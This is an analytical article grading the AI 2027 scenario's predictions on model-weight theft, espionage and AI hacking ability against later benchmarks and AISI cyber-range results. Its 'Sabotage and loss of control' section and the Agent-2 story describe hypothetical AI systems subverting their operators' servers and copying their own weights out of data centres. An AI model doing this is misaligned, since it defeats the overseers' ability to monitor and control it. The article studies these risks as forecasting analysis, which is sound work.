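# AI 2027's security and hacking predictions compared with what happened in 2025 and 2026

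## The scenario, its calendar and the scale for rating security

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario about the near future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, from the middle of 2025 through 2027, when AI systems come to outdo people at every task. OpenBrain guards its models poorly, Chinese spies steal its research and eventually one of the models, and the models themselves become strong hackers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement published with the story, gives dates and numbers for these developments.

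### Who wrote it and what they claim for it

In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario of the years to 2026. The five authors say it got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in written steps, all more than a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI later hired him as a researcher. He left in mid-2024 after a public split and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lifland ranks first on the forecasting leaderboard of RAND, a US research organisation. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was still finishing his computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it readable.

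The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises (war games in which players act as companies and governments) informed the plot, and more than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. For the security numbers, Dean also used anonymous polls of security professionals: 27 responses from a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024 and ten from an online session the following January. Both samples are small, and everyone in them had chosen to attend an event about AI security.

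*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast, not as advice, though it calls it only "one of many possible futures". The scenario is so detailed because vague claims about the future are hard to check. The same group's next major scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends a course for governments to follow. Such a detailed forecast as *AI 2027* will get some particulars wrong even if its outline is right, so the fair way to judge it is to check whether and when each prediction came true.

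On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to clarify the year in the title. At publication, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), but their medians were somewhat later. This can happen when a forecast has a long tail, because the later years together can outweigh 2027 even if each is less likely on its own. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply, was 2030. If 2027 passed without such systems, that would contradict the scenario but not the authors' full forecast.

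### Where December 2026 falls

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | AI agents reach the public and often fail; coding agents start to change programming | Due |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is also a good hacker | Due |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain releases Agent-1; its security is typical of a fast-growing tech company | Due |
| Mid 2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research and plans to steal a model | Due |
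| Late 2026 | A cheaper Agent-1 appears; the US Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain, including for cyber work | Due |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped | Not yet due |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2; the US answers with cyberattacks | Not yet due |
| March 2027 onwards | AI systems automate coding, then research | Not yet due |

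The scenario splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending only in the later part of 2027, so the choice between them does not affect any prediction that is already due. Dean's supplement follows the race version. He gives figures for December 2024, which had passed when he published, and for December 2025, December 2026, and April, August and December 2027.

The authors called their forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the AI systems in the story speed up AI research itself, which the authors think is much harder to predict. They say the progress in their 2027 scenario could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. The predictions now due are therefore the ones they had most reason to trust, and a miss among them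 is more informative than a miss in 2028 would be. This applies more to hacking ability than to espionage, because benchmark scores form a trend that forecasters can extend and thefts from AI companies do not. To forecast thefts, Dean had to rely on judgement, his polls and historical comparisons, such as the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

Real progress has also been slower than the scenario's calendar. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the measurable predictions were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace and found most of the qualitative ones on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, the twenty months from April 2025 to December 2026 would have covered thirteen to fifteen months of the story, reaching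 the events it sets between May and July 2026. A prediction for late 2026 that has not come true may therefore still come true later.

The team has since shortened its timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi described a further shift in the same direction later in the year.

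### Weights and secrets

A thief can want two quite different things from an AI company.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, free of the company's monitoring and restrictions. A frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability, can have trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, and Dean assumed that the leading models would take up 4 terabytes in December 2025 and 8 a year later. RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights partly because their size helps the defender, since a file of terabytes is slow to move and comparatively easy to monitor. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a company can let staff use the model through software that does not allow copying.

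Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished know-how behind a model, such as its architecture, its training recipe or a better way of cleaning data. Much of this is very compact. RAND observed that a model's architecture can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found such knowledge spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, where a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give it away. Experts consulted for the report said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Other secrets are bulky, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code.

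By Dean's figures, stealing secrets would take one kilobyte of traffic a month, roughly a paragraph of text, while stealing weights would take two terabytes a month. He described the gap as a factor of about a million, but his own figures give about two billion, which strengthens his point that secrets are much harder to guard. He also estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading US company had fairly broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. A rival could therefore acquire secrets by hiring one of these employees, without a break-in.

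Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, the method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. It may also lose its value within weeks if others discover it too. The two categories overlap a little, because the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

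### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale rates a system by the strongest kind of attack it can reliably keep out. The 2024 report sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and matched each class to a security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Team | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
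| SL2 | Opportunistic or low-priority attacks by professional hackers | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million |
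| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget covers a single operation. State attackers also have legal cover, access to communications networks, and infrastructure they built over years or decades.

The classes rate individual operations, not the groups that run them. A skilled group's two-week opportunistic attack on a minor target counts as second class. The top states can each run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year, but only a handful of fifth-class ones. An attack on a company by a state-linked group is therefore not enough to show an SL5 threat, and repelling one such attack does not show that the company could withstand a determined one.

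Insiders are hard to classify because someone like a disgruntled researcher has little money and no team but already has access. RAND put them in the third class because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a major criminal group, though some of the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND named them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Each higher level makes daily work less convenient. SL2 is mostly good ordinary practice applied everywhere, with the weights kept on servers, not laptops. At SL3 a company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, requires them to do so through hardened software and runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL4 calls for isolated storage and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave.

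RAND's report describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, without giving a probability. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim the system stops most of the matching attacker's operations. RAND drew its benchmark measures for each level from interviews with 32 experts, who often disagreed, most of all about what the strongest states can do. It did not intend the benchmarks as a compliance standard, and it warned that deciding whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial.

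### Separate levels for weights and for secrets

Dean kept RAND's attacker classes, split the scale in two and gave each half a numerical test. A company earns a given weights security level (WSL) if it has a 95% chance of stopping an operation of the matching class that tries to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months. At WSL3, for instance, the attacker is a million-dollar criminal operation or an insider.

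The figure applies to each attempt. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, so a company can meet its security level and still lose its weights to an attacker who keeps trying.

Two months is also long enough to steal an 8-terabyte file at about 1.5 megabytes a second, a rate that many home internet connections can sustain. Dean therefore saw restricting the fast connections out of data centres as the main challenge of reaching WSL3, because the file's size protects it only if outgoing bandwidth is limited.

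The secrets security level (SSL) needs a different measure because stealing secrets doesn't require moving a large file. Dean's test ranks a company's information from the past month by usefulness and takes the top ten kilobytes of plain text, which is a few pages. The company passes if there is a 95% chance that an attacker of the given class gets at most one of those ten kilobytes.

One company can thus have two ratings at once. Dean rates OpenBrain at level 3 for weights but only level 2 for secrets in December 2026. The main text of *AI 2027* uses SL2 and SL3 without separating weights from secrets, though its passage on OpenBrain's move to SL3 in mid-2026 is about the server that holds the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rate the two separately, and they consider it reasonable for a company to aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for what they call insights. They define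 their levels by the attackers a company must keep out and the measures needed to do so. Dean's definition, which uses kilobytes, is more exact but hard to apply from outside, because only people within the company could say which ten kilobytes mattered most last month.

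## What AI 2027 predicted about theft, spies and hacking

The story in *AI 2027* and Dean's year-end numbers mostly agree, but their differences can decide whether a prediction counts as correct. The authors have also reworded a few passages since the first version.

### The story in date order

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. The training that teaches the model to write code and browse the web by itself also makes it "a good hacker". That description is too vague to test, but a footnote about the model's public release in early 2026 forecasts a score of 85% on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. *AI 2027* equates that score with matching a top professional team on hacking tasks that take such a team four hours.

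In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees in early 2026. Its security is at SL2 on RAND's scale and it is working towards SL3, but defence against states is a long way off. According to another footnote, in an early copy of *AI 2027*, security lags because the company mostly blocks any measure that would slow research, although the roughly 150 people who work on security, about 5% of the staff, are very good at their jobs. Theft could also do more damage than a year earlier, when the worst a thief could do was take algorithmic secrets. If China stole Agent-1's weights, it could speed up its own AI research by nearly 50%.

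By mid-2026, OpenBrain keeps Agent-1's weights on a server that meets SL3. Chinese intelligence agencies, which already steal OpenBrain's secrets constantly at a low level, step up their plans to steal the weights, a harder task. They think they can do it with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that may be harder to steal, and they decide to wait. AI 2027 therefore predicts that China will prepare to steal weights in 2026 but will not steal them. Outsiders would not normally see those preparations.

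AI 2027 gives no start date for the theft of secrets. In a box on the later theft of model weights, it says that by February 2027 Chinese intelligence has probably had access to OpenBrain in various ways for years, keeping up with its secrets and occasionally stealing some code. It describes this as much harder to detect than a theft of weights. In the scenario, Russian spies also steal secrets from American AI companies, but Russia gains little from them because it has no notable AI project of its own.

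The prediction for late 2026 concerns Pentagon contracts, and its wording has changed. In the early copy of *AI 2027*, the Defense Department "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly" for cyber work, data analysis and research. In the current version, it quietly but significantly begins to scale up such contracts. A direct contract signed in 2025 would therefore fulfill the early prediction ahead of schedule, while the current prediction depends on whether the work then grew. Both versions have bureaucracy slowing the work down. In the early copy, the authors also guessed that the contract would be a flexible agreement called an Other Transaction, with the government's highest priority rating, but said they were not at all confident in that detail. They expected a public announcement that OpenBrain would not play up.

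The remaining events are not yet due. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its next model, Agent-2, might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by hacking into servers and installing copies of itself. The company limits knowledge of the model's full abilities to a small group, which a footnote puts at 200 of its own people and 50 officials. According to the main text, the group also includes "legions of CCP spies" who have been inside OpenBrain for years. The footnote mentions only several spies, many of them coerced by China, for example through family members who still live there.

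In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. Officials care most about its use in cyberwarfare. One copy is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands at once to search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. An AI that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single hardened site without outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

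In AI 2027, one spy is still sending secrets to Beijing in May 2027, after the theft and despite new security clearances. The government catches the spy that August by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees.

### The numbers for December 2024, 2025 and 2026

Dean gave these estimates for OpenBrain and its best internal model.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 |
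| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Compromised staff among them | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Top human equivalents, one working day | Under 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slowdown of DeepCent through US sabotage | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain through Chinese sabotage | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
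| Partial subversion by the AI | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Full subversion by the AI | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Self-exfiltration by the AI | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The security levels are rounded down. Dean also published a version with decimals, in which OpenBrain's protection of its weights goes from 2.2 to 2.7 to 3.3 and its protection of secrets from 1.5 to 2.0 to 2.4. Protection of the weights therefore rises steadily rather than jumping from 2 to 3 during 2026, and a company that was nearly at level 3 by the end of 2025 would fit the forecast well.

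He expected the leading companies to keep their weights at the same security level in 2025 because they had little reason to raise it. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic used the weights in their daily research, and that this broad access helped the research. A theft would also matter less because DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, had brought freely available models close to the best American ones. He thought that Google, an older and larger company, might already be at level 3. In the forecast for 2026, companies have more reason to protect their weights because the models begin to speed up AI research itself, so a lead of about six months over China can compound. They then restrict the fast connections out of their data centres.

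Dean expected OpenBrain to stay at level 2 security for its secrets throughout 2026. He thought that in 2024 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner or a targeted phishing email might have been enough to obtain something important. To reach level 3, the company would have to guard against insiders while 2,000 people have access to the most valuable information. He thought companies were unlikely to change how their offices and staff work that much.

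DeepCent's security for weights goes from 0 to 1 to 3 over the same dates, and its security for secrets stays at 0 until the end of 2026, when it reaches 1. Dean saw little point in secrecy for a company that publishes its models and trails the Americans. He attributed the rise in 2026 to the Chinese government, which takes over the leading AI effort in the middle of the year and fears American sabotage.

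The forecast of compromised staff covers only privileged employees, whom Dean defined as those with authorised access to more than a tenth of the 20 kilobytes of sensitive text that had been most useful over the past 30 days. Compromised employees are those actively leaking to the other side, either as spies or because someone is forcing them. Their forecast share of privileged employees rises from 0.5% to 0.7% and then 1%, as governments pay more attention to AI. Twenty compromised employees would be a serious problem for a company, but they are hardly "legions". Public evidence could show that there are at least one or two, but it could not show that there are twenty or that there are none.

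### From puzzles to teams of hackers

Cybench's 40 puzzles are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a team has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Cybench measures their difficulty by first-solve time, the time the fastest team took in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Dean fitted an S-shaped curve, a pattern that many benchmarks have followed, to past scores and used it to predict 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026.

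His forecast has three conditions. It covers the best model inside a company, which he expected to be ahead of anything the public could use. The model may submit up to ten answers per puzzle and learns each time whether the answer was right. Its computing power may cost no more than a human would be paid for the same work. Scores from tests run under other conditions may not be comparable with the forecast, since allowing only one attempt per puzzle will tend to lower a score and an unlimited budget may raise it.

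Because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, Dean introduced the hacking horizon. An AI has a horizon of T if it can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people time T. To convert a benchmark score into a horizon, he first assumed that an AI that solves practically all competition puzzles up to a given length can complete half of all hacking tasks of that length, because competition puzzles are more clearly specified than real targets. He then divided that length by five. A perfect Cybench score covers puzzles of up to 25 hours, so it gives a horizon of 5 hours.

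He divided by five because he guessed that a team facing a real target would have to try about five approaches before one worked, whereas competition organisers make sure a puzzle has a solution. This argument is loose, because if dead ends make a real task take people longer, that alone could raise the AI's horizon, which counts human time. The division makes more sense as a general discount for how much messier real targets are than puzzles, but the supplement gives no measurement of how large that discount should be. Without the division, the forecast for December 2026 would be 25 hours.

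Dividing by five also seems to explain an apparent conflict with the story. The footnote about early 2026 has Agent-1 matching top teams on four-hour tasks, while Dean's horizon for December 2025 is only 50 minutes. Four hours divided by five is 48 minutes, so the four hours probably refers to competition puzzles and the 50 minutes to real tasks.

The horizon grows fivefold during 2025 and sixfold during 2026, doubling about every five months. After that Dean had no benchmark left to extrapolate, so he tied hacking ability to his team's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. The horizon then reaches 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December. These later figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that AI systems will by then be doing most of the research, so they give little information about hacking itself.

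Dean then converted the horizon into "top human equivalents", the number of top security professionals an AI could replace for a given length of time. A horizon of 5 hours for a team of five is 25 hours of work, which is about what three people do in an 8-hour day. By this measure, an AI in December 2026 could do the hacking that about three top professionals would do in one working day.

| Date | Horizon | Hours of work (horizon × 5) | Divided by an 8-hour day | Figure in Dean's table |
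|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.1 | Under 1 |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 25 | 3.1 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 2,000 | 250 | 250 |

The entry for December 2025 should be about half a person, so the table overstates the AI's ability at that date. Dean made the same calculation for a 200-hour project, roughly a month of hard work, and found that the AI of December 2026 would equal an eighth of a person. The forecast therefore describes an AI useful for an afternoon's hacking but nowhere near able to run a month-long operation on its own, the kind that matters most in espionage.

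Two steps in the conversion are generous. Dean defined top human equivalents by tasks that the AI completes 95% of the time, but he calculated them from the horizon, which requires only 50%. He also assumed that only the total hours of work matter, not how many people share them. He knew that large teams lose some efficiency but can also gain from working in parallel. He was unsure how to model either effect, so he assumed that they cancel out. The horizon is therefore a sounder number than the top human equivalent to compare with test results.

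### Sabotage and loss of control

The sabotage percentages are Dean's estimates of how much each side reduces the other's "progress multiplier", which is *AI 2027*'s term for how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. For December 2026 he gave DeepCent a multiplier of 1.5 and a 2% slowdown, so without American sabotage the multiplier would have been about 1.53. No outsider could detect a difference that small, and DeepCent itself might not notice it. The forecast for 2026 also includes some minor data poisoning by both countries, which means slipping harmful examples into the rival's training data. Sabotage becomes important only after the theft in 2027, and by that December it slows DeepCent by 40% and OpenBrain by 5%.

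The last three rows of the table cover an AI that works against its operators. Partial subversion means the AI gains control of enough of its company's computers to run work that nobody monitors, and people cannot regain control without shutting the machines down entirely. Full subversion means it controls a whole cluster, including the switches, so people would have to intervene physically. Self-exfiltration means it copies itself to storage outside where its operators intended it to stay.

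Dean called his percentages success probabilities. They estimate whether a model could do these things, not whether it would try. He derived them from one of the polls of security professionals, who judged that an AI would need a hacking horizon of about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year, before it could take over its own servers or escape from a data centre with SL4 security. A horizon of 5 hours is 600 times too short. He then lowered the results to allow for better security. For DeepCent's model of December 2027, the horizon alone implied a 50% chance of escape, which he cut to 10%.

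The forecast of under 1% is for a model escaping with its own weights from a well-guarded data centre. An AI agent breaking out of a test environment, or into another company's systems, would not by itself contradict it. The forecast is also consistent with the story's finding about Agent-2 in January 2027, because the safety team there asks what the model could do after it had escaped.

### What the polls can support

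Dean's surveys of security professionals shaped several of these numbers. In the November 2024 poll, participants could agree, disagree or stay neutral on three statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law pushes it and the government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 | 5 |
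| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 would take under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 | 15 |

The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft was more likely than not. It is not the probability of a theft, since someone who put the chance at 55% would have counted the same as someone who was certain. The statement also covers any state and any time before 2030, so a theft in 2029 would prove those 21 people right and the scenario's date wrong by two years.

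Even if the 27 people polled had been a random sample of security professionals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 89%. They were not a random sample, because people who expect states to steal AI models are more likely to attend a workshop on AI security. The poll does show that the theft in *AI 2027* was not a fringe idea among people who work on the problem, but it doesn't measure how likely the theft is or support the February 2027 date.

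In the online session of January 2025, participants gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after screening, and a 32% chance for a Chinese project. They gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn within a month of a theft of weights in 2027, and a 42% chance that Stargate (OpenAI's planned giant data centre) or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. With ten participants, one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% shifts the average by ten percentage points.

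The spy question gives a rough check on the forecast of compromised staff. If each person is equally likely to be a spy, a 51% chance of at least one among 200 people implies a rate of about 0.36%, or one in 280. Dean assumed 0.5% for 2024 and 1% for 2026. A higher rate is reasonable because he was describing an ordinary company and the participants were judging a screened project, but how much higher was his own judgement.

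He also adjusted two other poll results upward. The polls gave a 47% chance of quick detection, and he forecast that the government would find out within four weeks. They gave a 42% chance of SL5 by 2028, and he predicted it for the end of 2027. His reason in both cases was that the scenario has AI advancing quickly and the government paying close attention. These changes make the numbers consistent with the scenario, but they also mean that the polls are not independent evidence for it.

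The participants' estimates of the hacking horizon are even less reliable. They said that if China's AI had a horizon of one day, the US would need a horizon of about 23 days to gain an extra month's lead through sabotage within three months. The figure was 271 days for an AI that takes over its own servers and 303 days for one that escapes. Nobody had built a system with any of these abilities, so the participants had no cases to learn from. If the figures are averages, a single very large answer could also have raised them.

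### The size and speed of the theft

*AI 2027* describes thieves stealing Agent-2 with the help of an insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. They copy a file of about 3 terabytes from about 25 servers, taking about 4% of it, or roughly 100 gigabytes, from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

The 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes add up to 2.5 terabytes, slightly less than the full 3 terabytes. The file was 2.5 terabytes in the early copy of *AI 2027*, and a later revision seems to have enlarged it without changing the pieces. At 4% of 3 terabytes, each piece would be 120 gigabytes.

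A larger discrepancy between the story and the supplement is the size of the model. Dean has a frontier model grow from 8 terabytes in December 2026 to 10 in April 2027, which implies about 9 in February, but the file that China steals is only about 3. Part of the gap may come from how many bytes each number in the file takes up. The supplement assumes one byte. The early copy of the story gave Agent-2 5 trillion numbers in 2.5 terabytes, or half a byte each, and a model can be compressed this far with some loss of quality. At half a byte per number, Dean's 9 terabytes would shrink to 4.5, still 50% larger than the stolen file.

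The theft could be as fast as AI 2027 describes whether the file is 3 or 10 terabytes, as long as the connections are open. Moving 3 terabytes in two hours takes an average of about 0.4 gigabytes a second, and moving 10 takes about 1.4. The story's data centre can send out around 100 gigabytes a second, so even the larger file would use under 2% of its capacity.

The theft's reliance on fast connections fits awkwardly with OpenBrain's security level. Dean puts OpenBrain at level 3 for weights two months before the theft, and his level 3 depends mainly on restricting such connections. His test for that level allows a thief two months, about 700 times as long as China takes. OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections only after the theft. According to a footnote in the early copy of *AI 2027*, this raises the company to a version of level 4, at which another theft of the same kind would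 need more than three months to get the file out. *AI 2027* thus seems to count one measure twice, for level 3 in 2026 and for level 4 in 2027. This leaves the forecast ambiguous about how fast data can leave the building where the weights are at level 3, which matters for judging whether a real company has reached that level.

The theft is not evidence that OpenBrain fell short of level 3, because a Chinese state operation with inside help is at least one class above the attacks level 3 is meant to stop.

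### Why China steals only once

In the story, China steals one model and then has to train its own. One reader, in an online discussion of the scenario, called this naive. The reader argued that a determined state that has people inside the company and already knows how the models work should be able to steal more than once or twice. It might also not need the weights, because it could train its own model on the answers the American model gives to paying customers. This method, called distillation, copies some of a model's ability without a break-in.

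One of the authors agreed that China could very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and said the choice had been a toss-up, decided by two considerations. First, OpenBrain and the US government can quite quickly and easily make another theft much harder and, above all, much slower to prepare. Second, China is only two or three months behind through 2027, so by the time a second operation succeeded, the stolen model would be worth too little to justify the extra effort. The author did not answer the point about distillation, and added that the team had explored sabotage less than it deserved. The story assumes that the two countries' cyberattacks roughly cancel out. If attack turned out to be easier than defence, cyberattacks could slow both AI projects a great deal.

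A commenter who read a draft before publication was more sympathetic to the objection. Limits on outgoing data work best when the model is a huge file. The commenter thought companies had since moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Such models are easier to steal, and someone could distil the results of the extra training into a different model. The commenter guessed that China would have stolen the product of this training again, and probably a full set of weights too. The commenter also pointed out that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes really good in December 2027, so expecting two thefts means expecting China to get two of the three.

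The number of thefts can't be checked yet because the prediction is about 2027. But a Chinese company could distill an American model in 2025 or 2026, well before the story's date for the theft. The supplement's security levels would not reflect this, because they measure how well a company guards its files and its staff's knowledge. If Chinese companies gain much of the value of American models through distillation, the predictions about weights could all come true without covering the main way the technology spread.

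### Hacking before bioweapons

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. He argued that AI was already improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies or dangerous chemicals, and that there are many more hackers than would-be terrorists. This prediction is not part of the joint forecast, and he presented it as his own opinion, which the rest of the team did not necessarily share.

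AI 2027's prediction is more about when people become alarmed than about when AI gains dangerous abilities. In the story, by late 2025 Agent-1 is a good hacker and could also give substantial help to someone designing a biological weapon. Officials first take an interest in Agent-2's hacking in February 2027, and the scare over biological weapons comes in July, when outside testers find that a cheaper public model can guide amateurs in designing them.

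Alexander thought the order mattered for politics. He expected governments to come under intense pressure to step in once AI systems became expert hackers. He thought this would lead to restrictions on freely published models, because their makers could not guarantee that nobody would retrain them for hacking. Fear of Chinese AI hackers would also hurt those who want to pause AI development. One benefit, he thought, was that governments would already have faced the hard questions about AI security, and might have some rules in place, by the time an AI could help make a biological weapon.

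He did not say how to measure alarm. The closest thing to a test is probably which danger first led companies or governments to withhold a model or restrict who could use it. People could still dispute the result, because a company can quietly take precautions against biological misuse years before the public worries about it.

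## Tests of how well AI models can hack

Dean forecast Cybench scores of 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026, for an internal model given ten answers per puzzle and a human's budget. Developers mostly publish scores for models they release, and they choose their own number of attempts and spending limits, so a published 80% or 100% doesn't by itself show whether he was right. Longer and harder tests run by people who don't sell the models provide more useful evidence.

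In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used words rather than a number to grade the prediction that Agent-1 would be a good hacker. They thought AI's ability to help human hackers seemed "very strong", but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". AIs' ability to hack on their own matters more for the rest of the scenario, in which thousands of copies of Agent-2 work without human hackers. Better evidence on this arrived two months later.

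### How fast hacking ability has grown

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In its early tests, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's newest model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could solve these puzzles before April 2025.

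AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates how quickly the length of the tasks is growing. It assigns each puzzle in a fixed set the time a human expert would need, then calculates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. That figure is not directly comparable with Dean's horizon of 50 minutes for December 2025, because he requires success on only half of the tasks and counts the time of a five-person team instead of one expert. AISI also deliberately holds scores down by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so that old and new models remain comparable.

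Growth rates are easier to compare. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or slightly less than threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. This almost exactly matches Dean's forecast from about a year earlier, in which the length doubles every 4.6 months during 2026.

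The agreement is partly luck, since AISI's estimate had nearly halved in three months. But the later estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model AISI leaves out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived from the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete.

Then two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did too well for the set of puzzles to measure them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. Both models were clearly above the earlier trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also weak here, because AISI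 timed people on just over a third of the tasks and has few timings for the six longest. Dean's level for December 2026 is 25 hours of one person's work, about twice the longest task in the set, so AISI needed a different kind of test to measure it.

### A 20-hour attack on a simulated company

AISI's "cyber ranges" are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours.

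In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had given this version to its partners. The newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the April version had got stuck in the office systems that come before the machinery.

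Dean's linear rule treats 20 hours of one person's work as 4 hours for a team of five. He forecast a 5-hour horizon for December 2026, and his curve would pass 4 hours around mid-November. The newer Mythos Preview finished the attack in more than half of its attempts by May, so by this measure it was about six months ahead of his forecast.

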